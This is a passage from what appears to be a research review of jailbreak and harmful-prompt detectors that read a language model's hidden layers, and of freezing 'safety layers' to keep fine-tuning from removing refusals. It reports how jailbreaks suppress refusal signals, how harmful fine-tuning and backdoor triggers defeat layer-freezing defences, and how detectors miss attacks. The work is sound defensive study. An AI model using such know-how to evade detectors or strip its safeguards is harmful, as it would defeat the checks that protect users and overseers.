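| Features from the eight best layers | 85.9 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Features from all layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Features from all layers, random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

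Using the sequence of layers scores 1.5 to 1.9 points higher than using the final layer alone, and only 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than using the best single layer. On WildJailbreak with OLMo2, the final layer alone scored 96.3 and the full detector scored 98.4. Giving the classifier the scores from all layers without computing features was no better than using the best single layer, so any benefit from the sequence depends on the choice of features.

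It is hard to tell which features matter. The paper singles out the onset layer as the most useful, but two comparisons that should be nearly equivalent give different estimates of its effect. Adding the onset features last raised Llama's score by 0.2 points, while removing the onset layer from the full set lowered it by 0.9.

The most surprising result is that a detector using random directions, chosen without any information about where harm lies at any layer, still scores 77 to 80. This may be partly because almost any direction picks up some of the differences in wording between harmful and harmless prompts. Two of the eight sets, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, also contain only harmful prompts, so a detector that flags too many prompts isn't penalised on them.

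The paper also tested whether the model uses the directions by removing one from the hidden state at a single layer while the model responded to 200 jailbreak prompts. Removing it at the layer where the scores rose most steeply lowered Llama's refusal rate from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing it at layer 4 or 30 lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. The result suggests that the direction matters for refusal, though the experiment lacks a control that removes a random direction at the same layer. The result also doesn't show that the direction represents harm, because hidden states at the last token mostly reflect the decision to refuse.

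### Position matters more than movement

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested the importance of the path more directly. They used nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, and seven sets of prompts. At each layer, they measured in three ways whether the last-token hidden state lies on the safe or the unsafe side:

- by its distances to the mean safe and mean unsafe hidden states
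- by its average cosine distances to the eight nearest safe and eight nearest unsafe training prompts
- by the score of a linear probe

Each of the three measures gives one sequence per prompt, and the method reduces each sequence to 13 features. Seven describe position, such as the final score and the share of layers on the unsafe side. Two describe movement towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next, and four describe shape, such as the first crossing of the boundary. A linear classifier then combines all 39 features.

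Sim and Park measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Position features, which measure how far a prompt lay on the unsafe side and in how many layers, reached 0.954 on their own. Movement features alone reached 0.900 and shape features alone 0.851. The full detector reached 0.955, so adding movement and shape to position improved detection by almost nothing.

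This conflicts with HERALD's results less than it seems to. Sim and Park would count HERALD's mean and rise as position features. Its other features, monotonicity, curvature and onset, added 0.8 to 1.1 points of F1. Sim and Park's conclusion seems safer, because that gain is small and was measured on fewer models, in tables with several inconsistencies.

Their results also show that reading several layers helps. The best single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.941, only 0.014 lower than the full detector's, but the difference in performance is larger when the detector is allowed to flag very few harmless prompts. The table shows the share of harmful prompts detected, averaged over the nine models.

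| Harmless prompts flagged | Best single layer | Linear probes on all layers | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.1% | 38.5% | 40.9% |
| 3% | 56.4% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| 5% | 68.6% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

When 3% or 5% of harmless prompts are flagged, simply combining the probe scores from all layers gives nearly all of the full detector's improvement over the single-layer probe. On the three hardest sets, which contain real user messages and prompts labelled by people, most of that improvement disappears at the strictest setting, where 1% of harmless prompts are flagged. At that setting, the single-layer probe detected 20.0% of the harmful prompts in these sets, and the full detector detected 20.6%.

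### Loss of accuracy on new data

Sim and Park also trained the detectors on six of the seven sets and tested them on the remaining one. The average AUROC fell to 0.842 for the best single layer and 0.898 for the full detector. A simpler detector, which projects each layer's hidden state onto the difference between the class means, reached 0.889. With all seven sets in the training data, it had scored 0.911, below the best single layer's 0.941.

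The contrast is clearer on the hardest sets. With one of these sets left out of training and the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the full detector found only 29.1% of the harmful ones, while a version that used only distances to the class means found 37.5%. Sim and Park traced this gap to the linear probes by measuring the distance between the classes relative to the spread within them. This ratio fell from 2.80 on the training sets to 0.85 on the new set for the probes, but only from 1.05 to 0.96 for the class means.

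The difference between two means is a cruder measure than a trained boundary, and it seems to depend less on the details of phrasing that caused errors in Wang and colleagues' classifiers.

HERALD's results also depend heavily on its training data. With Llama-3.1-8B, its F1 on HarmBench was 97.6 after training on WildGuardMix but 84.9 after training on another dataset, Aegis. This 13-point difference is much larger than the one or two points gained by using the sequence instead of a single layer. A developer with limited time would probably gain more from varied training prompts than from a better summary of the layers.

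### Looking for refusal words

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that the model is about to refuse, without training a classifier. It builds a refusal vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for about 20 tokens associated with refusals, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately", and 0 for all others. At each layer, it applies the logit lens to the last-token hidden state and computes the cosine similarity between the resulting token scores and the refusal vector.

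The method chooses layers by comparing the average cosines of a few safe and unsafe prompts. It uses the range from the first to the last layer at which the difference between these averages exceeds its value at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, a model that accepts text and images, this range is layers 16 to 29. A prompt's score is the area under its cosine curve over the chosen layers. For example, with four layers, cosines of 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.014 give an area of 0.047, while 0.005, 0.006, 0.007 and 0.006 give 0.0185. A threshold between the two areas would flag only the first prompt.

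Jiang and colleagues tested three models that accept images. The average AUROC over four test sets was 0.922 for LLaVA, 0.903 for CogVLM and 0.826 for Qwen-VL-Chat. The best competing method, which examines the model's gradients, reached 0.798, 0.776 and 0.721.

The choice of layers mattered. On one set of image jailbreaks, the AUROC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502 (no better than guessing) with the remaining layers.

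The scores behind these averages vary widely between test sets. The AUROC for LLaVA was 0.997 on one set of image jailbreaks, where the harmless examples came from a general test of visual skills. Those examples differ from the jailbreaks in format as well as in harm, so the high score may partly reflect the format. XSTest is a better test of harm because it includes harmless prompts written to look dangerous. On XSTest, the AUROC was 0.868 for LLaVA, 0.834 for CogVLM and 0.762 for Qwen-VL-Chat. The paper gives no false-positive rates, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts a working threshold would flag.

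The method also has a structural weakness, because successful jailbreaks often work by suppressing refusal, the signal the detector relies on. In Jiang and colleagues' curves, the refusal signal is weaker and peaks later for jailbreak prompts than for direct harmful requests. At LLaVA's final layer, many malicious prompts scored lower than harmless ones. Reading earlier layers helps because some of the signal remains there, but a jailbreak that prevented the signal from forming at all would escape detection.

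### Combining a few selected layers

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues detect harmful prompts using a few layers that make different mistakes. They trained a probe on every layer and tested it on harmful prompts with added phrases. Different phrases reduced detection at different depths, so a probe on an early layer might still detect a prompt that a late-layer probe misses. The method keeps accurate layers that respond differently to the altered prompts, and joins their hidden states into one vector for a final classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B, it selected layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20.

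The experiments cover seven Llama and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. With Qwen3-8B, the detector was 95%, 96% and 99% accurate on three sets of prompts written to produce unsafe images, and it flagged no harmless text. With Llama-3.1-8B, it flagged 91% of the prompts in a separate jailbreak collection.

However, the training data are very narrow. The harmful examples are 1,000 captions of sexually explicit images, and the harmless ones are 1,000 sentences about the warmth and comfort of home life. A classifier can separate the two sets by learning to recognise cosy domestic scenes, but it would then treat any other text as harmful.

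The results on a broader set of 5,350 toxic and neutral texts suggest that something like this happened. With Qwen3-4B, the published precision is 84.46%, the recall 99.96% and the accuracy 84.43%. These figures can all be correct only if about 84.5% of the texts are toxic and the detector flags nearly all of the neutral ones too. Flagging every text would give about the same accuracy. The same calculation for four other models gives false-positive rates between 91% and 98%.

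The detector's scores contain some information about toxicity, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.78 on this set. But at a threshold that flags only 1% of neutral texts, the five models detect between 5% and 26% of the toxic ones. Liu and colleagues also report beating HiddenDetect on this set, by 84% to 74%, but this means little because a detector that flags everything would match the 84%. The training examples don't represent ordinary text, and using more layers can't make up for that.

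### Evidence before the last token

All of these detectors read only the last token, and they can miss a harmful request even when it is clearly present in the prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained last-token probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts for three models. The probes detected about 95% of new harmful requests. Doda then inserted the same requests into published jailbreak templates to make 900 prompts. Detection fell to 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, 87% for Mistral-7B and 64% for OLMo3-7B.

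The probes also flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Lowering the threshold to catch more jailbreaks would increase these false alarms. Making the probe's internal layer 16 times wider didn't help consistently, since it raised Llama's detection rate by 6 points but lowered OLMo3's by 8.

Doda next applied the same probes at every token. Some missed jailbreaks contained the original request word for word, and in all of these the probe gave a high score somewhere within the request. For Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.174.

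A control weakens this evidence that the probe first detects the harm and then stops detecting it. Taking the highest score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak prompt, but it flagged every harmless XSTest prompt too. For Llama, the highest score in the harmless prompts also averaged 0.998. A high score at some token is therefore almost no evidence that a prompt is harmful.

Doda's alternative uses the sequence of hidden states across all tokens. It fits one hidden Markov model to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states, each of which tends to produce certain kinds of vector. The detector flags a prompt if its sequence, after correcting for length, is sufficiently more probable under the model fitted to harmful prompts.

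| Model | Jailbreaks flagged, last token | Jailbreaks flagged, sequence | XSTest false alarms, last token | XSTest false alarms, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The improvement is large, and neither training nor the choice of threshold used any jailbreak prompts. But the test doesn't include harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates. The templates are long and elaborate, while XSTest prompts are short questions, so the sequence model may partly detect the template instead of the request. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

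Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, also use every token. They stack the hidden states of many prompts into a three-dimensional array of prompts, tokens and vector entries, then break it down into a small number of recurring patterns. They feed the strength of each pattern in a prompt to a classifier. They also use the results to decide which layers to skip while the model writes its answer. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusals had been removed, skipping these layers blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Disrupting the other 6% would be a serious drawback for most services.

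HERALD's average F1 on Qwen3-8B was 83.4 in reasoning mode, only 1.3 points lower than in normal mode. But HERALD reads the prompt before the reasoning begins, so it can't detect a harmful plan that the model works out later.

### How to judge a detector

False positives matter most because harmful prompts are usually rare. Sim and Park's detector found 75% of harmful prompts while flagging 5% of harmless ones. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, then in a million prompts it would catch 750 of the 1,000 harmful ones and raise 49,950 false alarms, so only 1.5% of its warnings would be correct. At a 1% false positive rate, with 40.9% of harmful prompts detected, 3.9% of warnings would be correct. Such a detector can be used to select prompts for a slower second check, but its warnings alone shouldn't trigger a refusal.

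Researchers need to fix the detection threshold before the test. Studies often report detection at a 1% or 5% false-positive rate by choosing the threshold from the test results, but an operator has no such results for future prompts. AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold, so it can't show whether the chosen one works. If harmless prompts about sensitive subjects score between 0.6 and 0.7 and harmful ones between 0.8 and 0.9, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags every harmless prompt.

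A sound test sets the threshold on one collection of harmless prompts and counts false alarms on others. These should include both everyday requests and harmless prompts that look dangerous. The test should report a separate false-alarm rate for each type, because the average can be low even when the rate on dangerous-looking prompts is high. The collections need to be large, because ten false alarms among 1,000 harmless prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

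To test a detector on unseen attacks, researchers should leave whole families of jailbreak out of training, not just individual prompts. A new request in a role-play template that appeared in training is hardly an unseen attack. Each family also needs harmless requests that use the same technique, or a detector can score well by recognising the technique rather than the harm. Good results would still be weak evidence that the detector can withstand a determined attacker, because inputs can be optimised to evade detectors of this kind.

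Any claim about the path through the layers also needs a single-layer baseline, trained on the same prompts, with the layer chosen on separate validation data. HERALD's lead shrank by up to half when the baseline was the best layer rather than the final one. If a detector that uses several layers still beats the best single layer, it should next be compared with a detector whose features ignore layer order, such as the average score and the share of layers above a threshold. Only a detector that also beats this second baseline gives evidence that the order of the layers matters.

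## Freezing the located layers during fine-tuning

Detectors don't change the model, so they can't stop fine-tuning from removing its refusals, which can happen when a company adapts an open model to its own data. If a band of middle layers produces the refusals, the obvious defence is to freeze that band and train the rest. Li and colleagues proposed this when they introduced the safety layers, and it works very well when the training data is harmless. Lee and colleagues tested it with a hundred harmful examples, and it failed on every model they tried.

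### How the defence works

Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning, or SPPFT, changes one thing about ordinary training. At each step, training computes a gradient g for every weight w, which shows how the weight should move to reduce the error. With η for the step size, SPPFT applies

w ← w − ηg for layers outside the band

w ← w for layers inside the band

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning leaves layers 6 to 12 fixed and updates the other 25. A frozen layer still performs the same calculation, but its output can change because its input can. Fine-tuning can alter layers 0 to 5, which may then pass the frozen layers hidden states they never received before.

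Li and colleagues trained their four models on 1,000 harmless examples from a collection of financial and general conversations, then asked them 520 harmful questions. As a control, they also froze all the layers below the band or all the layers above it. The table gives the share of harmful questions that each model answered.

| Model | Before training | All layers trained | Band frozen | Layers below frozen | Layers above frozen |
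|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.77% | 44.42% | 9.62% | 59.42% | 37.31% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.35% | 10.58% | 2.88% | 33.65% | 13.65% |
| Gemma-2B | 3.27% | 18.27% | 5.58% | 19.42% | 19.81% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.77% | 40.00% | 7.12% | 34.04% | 35.12% |

Llama-3 answered 30 of the harmful questions before training, 231 after full fine-tuning and 50 after fine-tuning with the band frozen. Results were similar with two other datasets, which also contained no harmful requests but were designed to weaken refusal. With each of them, full fine-tuning raised the share of harmful questions answered by about 58 percentage points on average, while SPPFT raised it by about 3 points with one and 4 with the other.

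The control that freezes the layers above the band is the best evidence that the band's position matters. It freezes 19 layers of Llama-3, nearly three times as many as the band contains, but gives far less protection, so training fewer weights can't explain the benefit. The control doesn't test exactly where the band should start and end. Testing that would require freezing a block of the same width shifted by two or three layers.

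The defence also seems to do little harm to performance. Llama-3 scored 0.285 for word overlap with reference answers with the band frozen and 0.277 without, and its general knowledge scores were almost equal. However, the paper gives no overlap score from before training, so we can't tell from these figures how much either version learned.

Freezing individual neurons worked much worse. When Li and colleagues froze scattered "safety-critical" neurons making up the same proportion of the model, Llama-3 answered 43.65% of the harmful questions, almost as many as after full fine-tuning. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), which introduced these neurons, had already found that freezing them helped only when the training set had ten examples and more than half of the neurons were frozen. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the neurons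 have more to do with understanding language than with safety. The earlier paper suggests that training may build new routes around the frozen neurons. That explanation could apply to frozen layers too.

### Adding harmful examples

Li and colleagues next mixed harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary ones and trained two of the models on the mixture. The table again shows the share of harmful questions the models answered.

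| Harmful examples added | Llama-2, all trained | Llama-2, band frozen | Phi-3, all trained | Phi-3, band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 26.0% | 7.9% | 59.4% | 8.1% |
| 100 (10%) | 53.7% | 25.6% | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| 200 (20%) | 93.5% | 68.3% | 98.8% | 78.8% |

At every level, SPPFT did better than both full fine-tuning and Lisa, a defence that limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. But at the highest level, the models defended with SPPFT still answered 68.3% and 78.8% of the harmful questions, so it offered little protection.

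Llama-2 with its band frozen answered about as many questions after 100 harmful examples (25.6%) as the unprotected model did after 50 (26.0%). Phi-3 with its band frozen reached 78.8% after 200 examples, a level the unprotected model passed between 50 and 100. In these tests, reaching the same level with the band frozen took roughly two to four times as many harmful examples. Freezing is therefore useful when a customer's data contains a few harmful examples, but much less useful against someone who can add more.

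The paper's assumptions fit the first case. It covers well-meaning users who train an open model themselves, and providers who train models for customers. It assumes that these providers remove openly harmful data before training and that their customers don't know which layers are frozen.

### Harmful and ordinary prompts stay separable

Lee and colleagues studied six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (built on the same base model), OLMo-2 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They damaged each model by training it on 5 to 100 harmful examples, then examined how its internals had changed.

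They trained a linear probe on the last-token hidden states of the undamaged model, using 200 harmful and 200 ordinary prompts from a single dataset, then applied it unchanged to the damaged model. After fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples, the models refused almost nothing, yet the probe still ranked harmful prompts above ordinary ones, with AUROCs between 0.750 and 0.995. A classifier given only the words of the prompts reached an AUROC of at most 0.846, and the probe scored higher than it in 67 of 72 comparisons.

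The probe was trained on these prompts, which inflates its score. On new prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 using the words alone, so in the worst case the hidden states improved AUROC by only 0.011.

Most of the separation also predates safety training. Lee and colleagues trained fresh probes on the base and chat versions of three of the models, using identical input. The AUROCs were 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that classifiers can sort prompts before any safety training. A model whose hidden states still separate the two kinds of prompt may therefore have lost everything that safety training added.

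Fine-tuning preserved the ranking of prompts better than their scores. The scores of all prompts shifted together, which makes a fixed threshold unreliable. In 49 of the 72 cases, the original threshold sorted at most 60% of prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Resetting it with ordinary prompts alone raised average accuracy on new prompts in Llama-3.1-8B from 60.2% to 71.3%. An operator who keeps using a probe after fine-tuning should therefore recalibrate it, though it still won't work as well as before.

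### The depth at which refusal returns

Lee and colleagues looked for the damage using a form of activation patching that runs the undamaged and the damaged model side by side on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's hidden states with those of the undamaged model, for every token of the prompt and then for every token of the reply. The layers above stayed damaged. They repeated this at different depths and counted the refusals.

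In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal returned abruptly between layers 12 and 15. The model refused at most 5% of harmful requests when the hidden state was replaced at layer 12, 77% to 91% at layer 15, and 90% to 93% at layer 18, which is about as many as before the damage. The recovery depth is the shallowest tested layer at which replacing the hidden state gives at least half the refusal rate obtained by replacing it at the last layer. This depth was 15 in all three runs of this comparison and averaged 17 in a separate set of runs that tested fewer requests. Across the six models, it lay between 47% and 81% of the way through the network.

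Recovery at layer 15 shows that the changes harmful training made to layers 16 to 31 don't abolish refusal on their own, because those layers can still turn a healthy hidden state into a refusal. The result doesn't show which of the layers up to 15 did the damage, or whether the changes in the lower and upper layers reinforce each other.

A control shows that refusal depends on which kind of prompt the replacement hidden state comes from. When it came from a harmless prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 10% of the time at any layer. When it came from a different harmful prompt, the model refused about 50% of the time at layer 18 and over 90% at layer 27. The hidden states at layer 27 seem to trigger refusal for almost any harmful request, while those at layer 18 still seem to depend on the particular request.

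A single direction was usually not enough to repair the damage. Adding the original refusal direction back into Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states raised refusal to 37% at best, compared with 92% originally. In Qwen2.5-14B, one setting raised refusal to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts. In OLMo-2-13B, however, one direction reproduced nearly all of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state.

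### Freezing everything up to that depth

If the damage lies at or below the recovery depth, freezing every layer up to that depth should protect refusal. This is stricter than SPPFT in one respect, because there are no trainable layers below the frozen ones to change their input. Lee and colleagues repeated the training on a hundred harmful examples with these layers frozen. The ranges in the table cover three runs, and "unsafe" is the share of replies to harmful requests that the guard model Llama-Guard-3 rated unsafe.

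| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before | Refusal, all trained | Refusal, frozen | Unsafe, all trained | Unsafe, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
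| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Freezing at least half of the layers, including those where patching had located the damage, made no difference to explicit refusal. The paper describes an attacker who knows which layers are frozen, but the attacker barely needs that knowledge here, because training updates whichever layers are not frozen.

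Lee and colleagues then applied patching to the newly damaged models to locate the damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing layers 0 to 5 left the recovery depth at layer 15, since the original site could still be trained. Freezing layers 0 to 17 moved it to layer 27 or 28, and freezing layers 0 to 23 moved it to about layer 29 or 30. In the other five models, the new recovery depth was two to nine layers above the frozen region.

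Some of this shift is inevitable because the two models are identical below the boundary, so replacing hidden states there changes nothing. But the new depth in Llama-3.1-8B is about ten layers above the boundary, much further than the freeze alone requires. The same region also showed up in a test in the opposite direction, where copying the damaged model's hidden states into the undamaged one at layer 28 cut its refusals from about 94% to zero. Hidden states from a model trained on harmless data left refusals at 78% to 85%.

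Freezing the bands published by Li and colleagues worked no better. After fine-tuning with gradients blocked in those bands, as in SPPFT, the four original models refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests, compared with over 92% before training. Gemma-2B had the highest refusal rates, at 12% to 19%. The published band was not clearly better than an equally wide band of higher layers on any of the four models.

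Freezing a band of middle layers also leaves the lowest layers trainable. When only the four lowest layers could change, refusal rates fell to between 0% and 32% in all six models, and Llama-Guard rated 50% to 95% of the replies unsafe. Freezing all but the last layer helped the two OLMo models. OLMo-2-7B kept 66% to 73% of its refusals and OLMo-2-13B kept 90% to 96%, but this leaves customers very little of the model to train.

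### A second way of scoring the replies

The refusal figures above count replies that contain a stock phrase such as "I cannot" and read as coherent text. Llama-Guard classifies replies by their content, and by that measure freezing reduced harm in all six models. The effect was small in Llama-3.1-8B and large in OLMo-2-13B. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network barely reduced harm.

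The difference comes from replies that contain no stock refusal phrase but still don't help. These made up 7% of replies after unrestricted training and 30% after training with the layers frozen. Two-thirds of them included a legal or ethical warning. Typically, the model repeated the request and added that it was illegal and unethical. Counting stock phrases misses these replies, so the refusal figures understate how much freezing helps. Even so, no frozen model came close to being as safe as it was before fine-tuning, when Llama-Guard rated at most 9% of replies unsafe.

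### A few harmful examples

Freezing the located layers preserves refusals when fine-tuning uses few harmful examples. After training on five such examples with all layers trainable, Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 5% of harmful requests. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, it refused 91% to 96%, as many as before training. Freezing the last 18 layers instead kept the refusal rate at only 16% to 24%, so the position of the frozen layers clearly matters here. The protection from freezing layers 0 to 17 still held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25.

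The limit varies between models. After 25 harmful examples, OLMo-2-7B kept 95–98% of its refusals, while Tulu kept 21–52% and Qwen kept 33–60%. In Yi, freezing either end of the network worked about equally well after ten examples, so this result doesn't support freezing the located layers in particular. OLMo-2-13B couldn't be tested because five or ten examples didn't remove its refusals even without freezing.

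A more realistic test mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data, with a hundred examples in total, on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of harmful examples | Refusal, all trained | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |

At 5%, the frozen model also learned most of its task. Its average error on reference answers, measured as negative log-likelihood, fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 when all layers were trained. Freezing would give real protection to a provider whose customers' data contains occasional harmful examples, though the model would learn its task slightly less well.

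### Why the two papers disagree

Comparing the training data resolves much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues' strongest results come from training sets with no harmful requests. Lee and colleagues didn't test the published bands on such data, so those results still stand. Lee and colleagues describe the earlier evaluation as using only backdoor or ordinary data, but it also included mixtures with up to 200 harmful examples, and SPPFT was already failing on those with the most harmful examples.

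The amount of harmful training data doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because both papers trained Llama-2-7B on a hundred harmful examples with layers 6 to 14 frozen. In Li and colleagues' test, the model answered 25.6% of harmful questions. In Lee and colleagues' test, it refused at most 10%, and Llama-Guard rated 81% to 90% of its replies unsafe, so a stricter definition of refusal can't account for the gap.

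The most obvious difference is that Li and colleagues' training set included 1,000 ordinary examples, while the later paper's included none. Ordinary examples may dilute the harmful ones or give the model something else to learn. The later paper's training also weakened refusals more, even with no layers frozen. Llama-2 answered 53.7% of harmful questions after Li and colleagues' training and refused at most 13% after the later paper's. The papers also used different harmful examples and training settings, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

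Treating 5% as a safe limit would be risky. It was five examples in Lee and colleagues' mixture and fifty in Li and colleagues'. Freezing worked in both, which suggests that the proportion matters as well as the number, but the models also differed. A provider would have to find the limit for its own model and usual training set size.

The papers also differ on whether the band's position matters. It clearly did with harmless data and with five harmful examples, but not with a hundred. This would make sense if every freeze fails given enough harmful data, but better-placed ones take more of it to fail. Position would then stop mattering once there was enough harmful data for even the best-placed freeze to fail.

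### Layers chosen without any harmful prompts

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, chose layers to freeze without looking at harm at all. They used linear CKA, the measure of whether two sets of hidden states arrange the same prompts in the same way, to compare each layer of an untouched chat model with its two neighbours on either side:

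δ(ℓ) = average of CKA(ℓ, ℓ − 2), CKA(ℓ, ℓ − 1), CKA(ℓ, ℓ + 1) and CKA(ℓ, ℓ + 2)

A low δ means the arrangement of the prompts changes quickly at that depth. The paper calls these layers "data-oblivious" because nearly the same ones stand out across datasets ranging from general instructions to school mathematics.

The located layers are also the ones fine-tuning relies on most. Liu and colleagues tested this by restoring groups of five layers in fine-tuned models to their original weights and measuring how much worse the model became at its new task. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rank correlation between δ and this drop in performance was between −0.84 and −0.88 on five datasets.

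They then froze the five layers with the lowest δ and trained the models on data containing a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the model's reply the worst possible score. Phi-3 appears twice because they tested it with two triggers.

| Model | All layers trained | Five lowest-δ layers frozen | Five highest-δ layers frozen |
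|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 35.0% | 9.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 22.0% | 2.2% | 12.7% |
| Phi-3-mini, first trigger | 74.3% | 42.7% | 51.7% |
| Phi-3-mini, second trigger | 67.7% | 16.3% | 46.7% |

The low-δ layers were the better choice every time, though freezing five of the least important layers also helped a good deal.

In Llama-2-7B, the fastest change occurs between layers 8 and 14, entirely inside the 6–14 band of Li and colleagues. A method that used no harmful prompts therefore found nearly the same layers. SPPFT may work partly because it freezes the layers that any fine-tuning would change most, whether or not they have a special role in safety. Liu and colleagues found that training only the low-δ layers reduced the error faster than training five other layers, so freezing them may slow all learning, including the learning of a backdoor. They didn't report how well the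 frozen models learned anything else in the backdoor test. Comparing the two kinds of band after equal progress on a harmless task would help settle the question.

### Why a located layer can be hard to defend

Patching can correctly identify the damage and still be a poor guide to where to put a defence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model refuses whenever a refusal score at the last layer is above 4, and the lower and upper halves of the network each add to this score.

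| | Lower half | Upper half | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 | 2 | 8 | Refuses |
| After harmful training | 1 | 1 | 2 | Answers |
| Same model, original state restored at the middle | 6 | 1 | 7 | Refuses |
| Harmful training with the lower half frozen | 6 | −3 | 3 | Answers |

The third row correctly shows that the damage is in the lower half. The upper half changed little in the first round of training because no larger change was needed. Once the lower half is frozen, training changes the upper half until the total falls below 4. Patching can't show that this is possible, because it keeps the upper half as it was after the first round.

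Lee and colleagues found roughly the same pattern in a real network. As they froze more of Llama-3.1-8B, the total change to the weights shrank to 0.55 of its size in unrestricted fine-tuning, while the average change in each matrix still being trained grew to 1.57 times its earlier size.

*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) defines localisation as finding the parameters that fine-tuning attacks mainly target, and scores each weight by how much its change during fine-tuning affects the model's behaviour. These scores describe one training run. Freezing the weights they identify produces a different run, to which the scores may not apply.

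Fine-tuning is also much better than random weight changes at getting around frozen layers. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites work in which a model stayed safe under random weight changes within a certain range, but fine-tuning moved the weights outside that range. A model that stays safe after random changes to its unfrozen layers may therefore still be easy to make unsafe by fine-tuning those layers.

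One response is to change what gets frozen. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that safety is spread over so many weights that no selection of individual ones can protect it. They rewrite each weight matrix W as

W̃ = WU

where the columns of U are the main directions along which the layer's inputs vary when the model refuses harmful requests. Each entry of W̃ combines many ordinary weights. Training then leaves fixed the entries to which refusals are most sensitive.

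They fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B model on an ordinary task and tested it with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. On their measure, where lower is safer, full fine-tuning scored 53.84. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the ordinary weights gave 33.95, 21.44 and 18.43, while freezing 10% of the rewritten entries gave 14.67. The gain is large for so small a frozen share, but the comparison covers only accidental damage from training on an ordinary task. The other 90% of the entries can still be trained, so harmful data could defeat this defence as it defeated layer freezing.

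Repairing a model after training has similar problems. Lee and colleagues restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models by removing the two largest components of the change that harmful training had made to each weight matrix. On Llama-3.1-8B, longer training cut the refusal rate after repair to about a third of the original, and an attack designed to counter the repair reduced it to zero. A warning system based on the shape of the weight changes caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

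Lee and colleagues recommend testing any such defence against an attacker who knows about it, and reporting the range of harmful examples over which it holds. They also recommend counting refused harmless prompts and running a matched control, which for freezing means freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the network. A provider can easily run the first test by freezing the chosen layers, repeating the harmful training on the rest, and increasing the number of harmful examples until the model stops refusing harmful requests.

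## Checking whether a model has kept its safety training

Anyone who fine-tunes or repairs a model, or downloads an open one from a stranger, needs to know whether it still refuses harmful requests. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found over 8,000 repositories of models with altered safety training on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. These models complied with 74% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals. The usual check is to send harmful requests and read the replies. Two recent tools, AMS and N-GLARE, inspect hidden states instead, without generating text. These checks are fast, but a model can pass one and still answer almost every harmful request.

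### AMS: separation and direction

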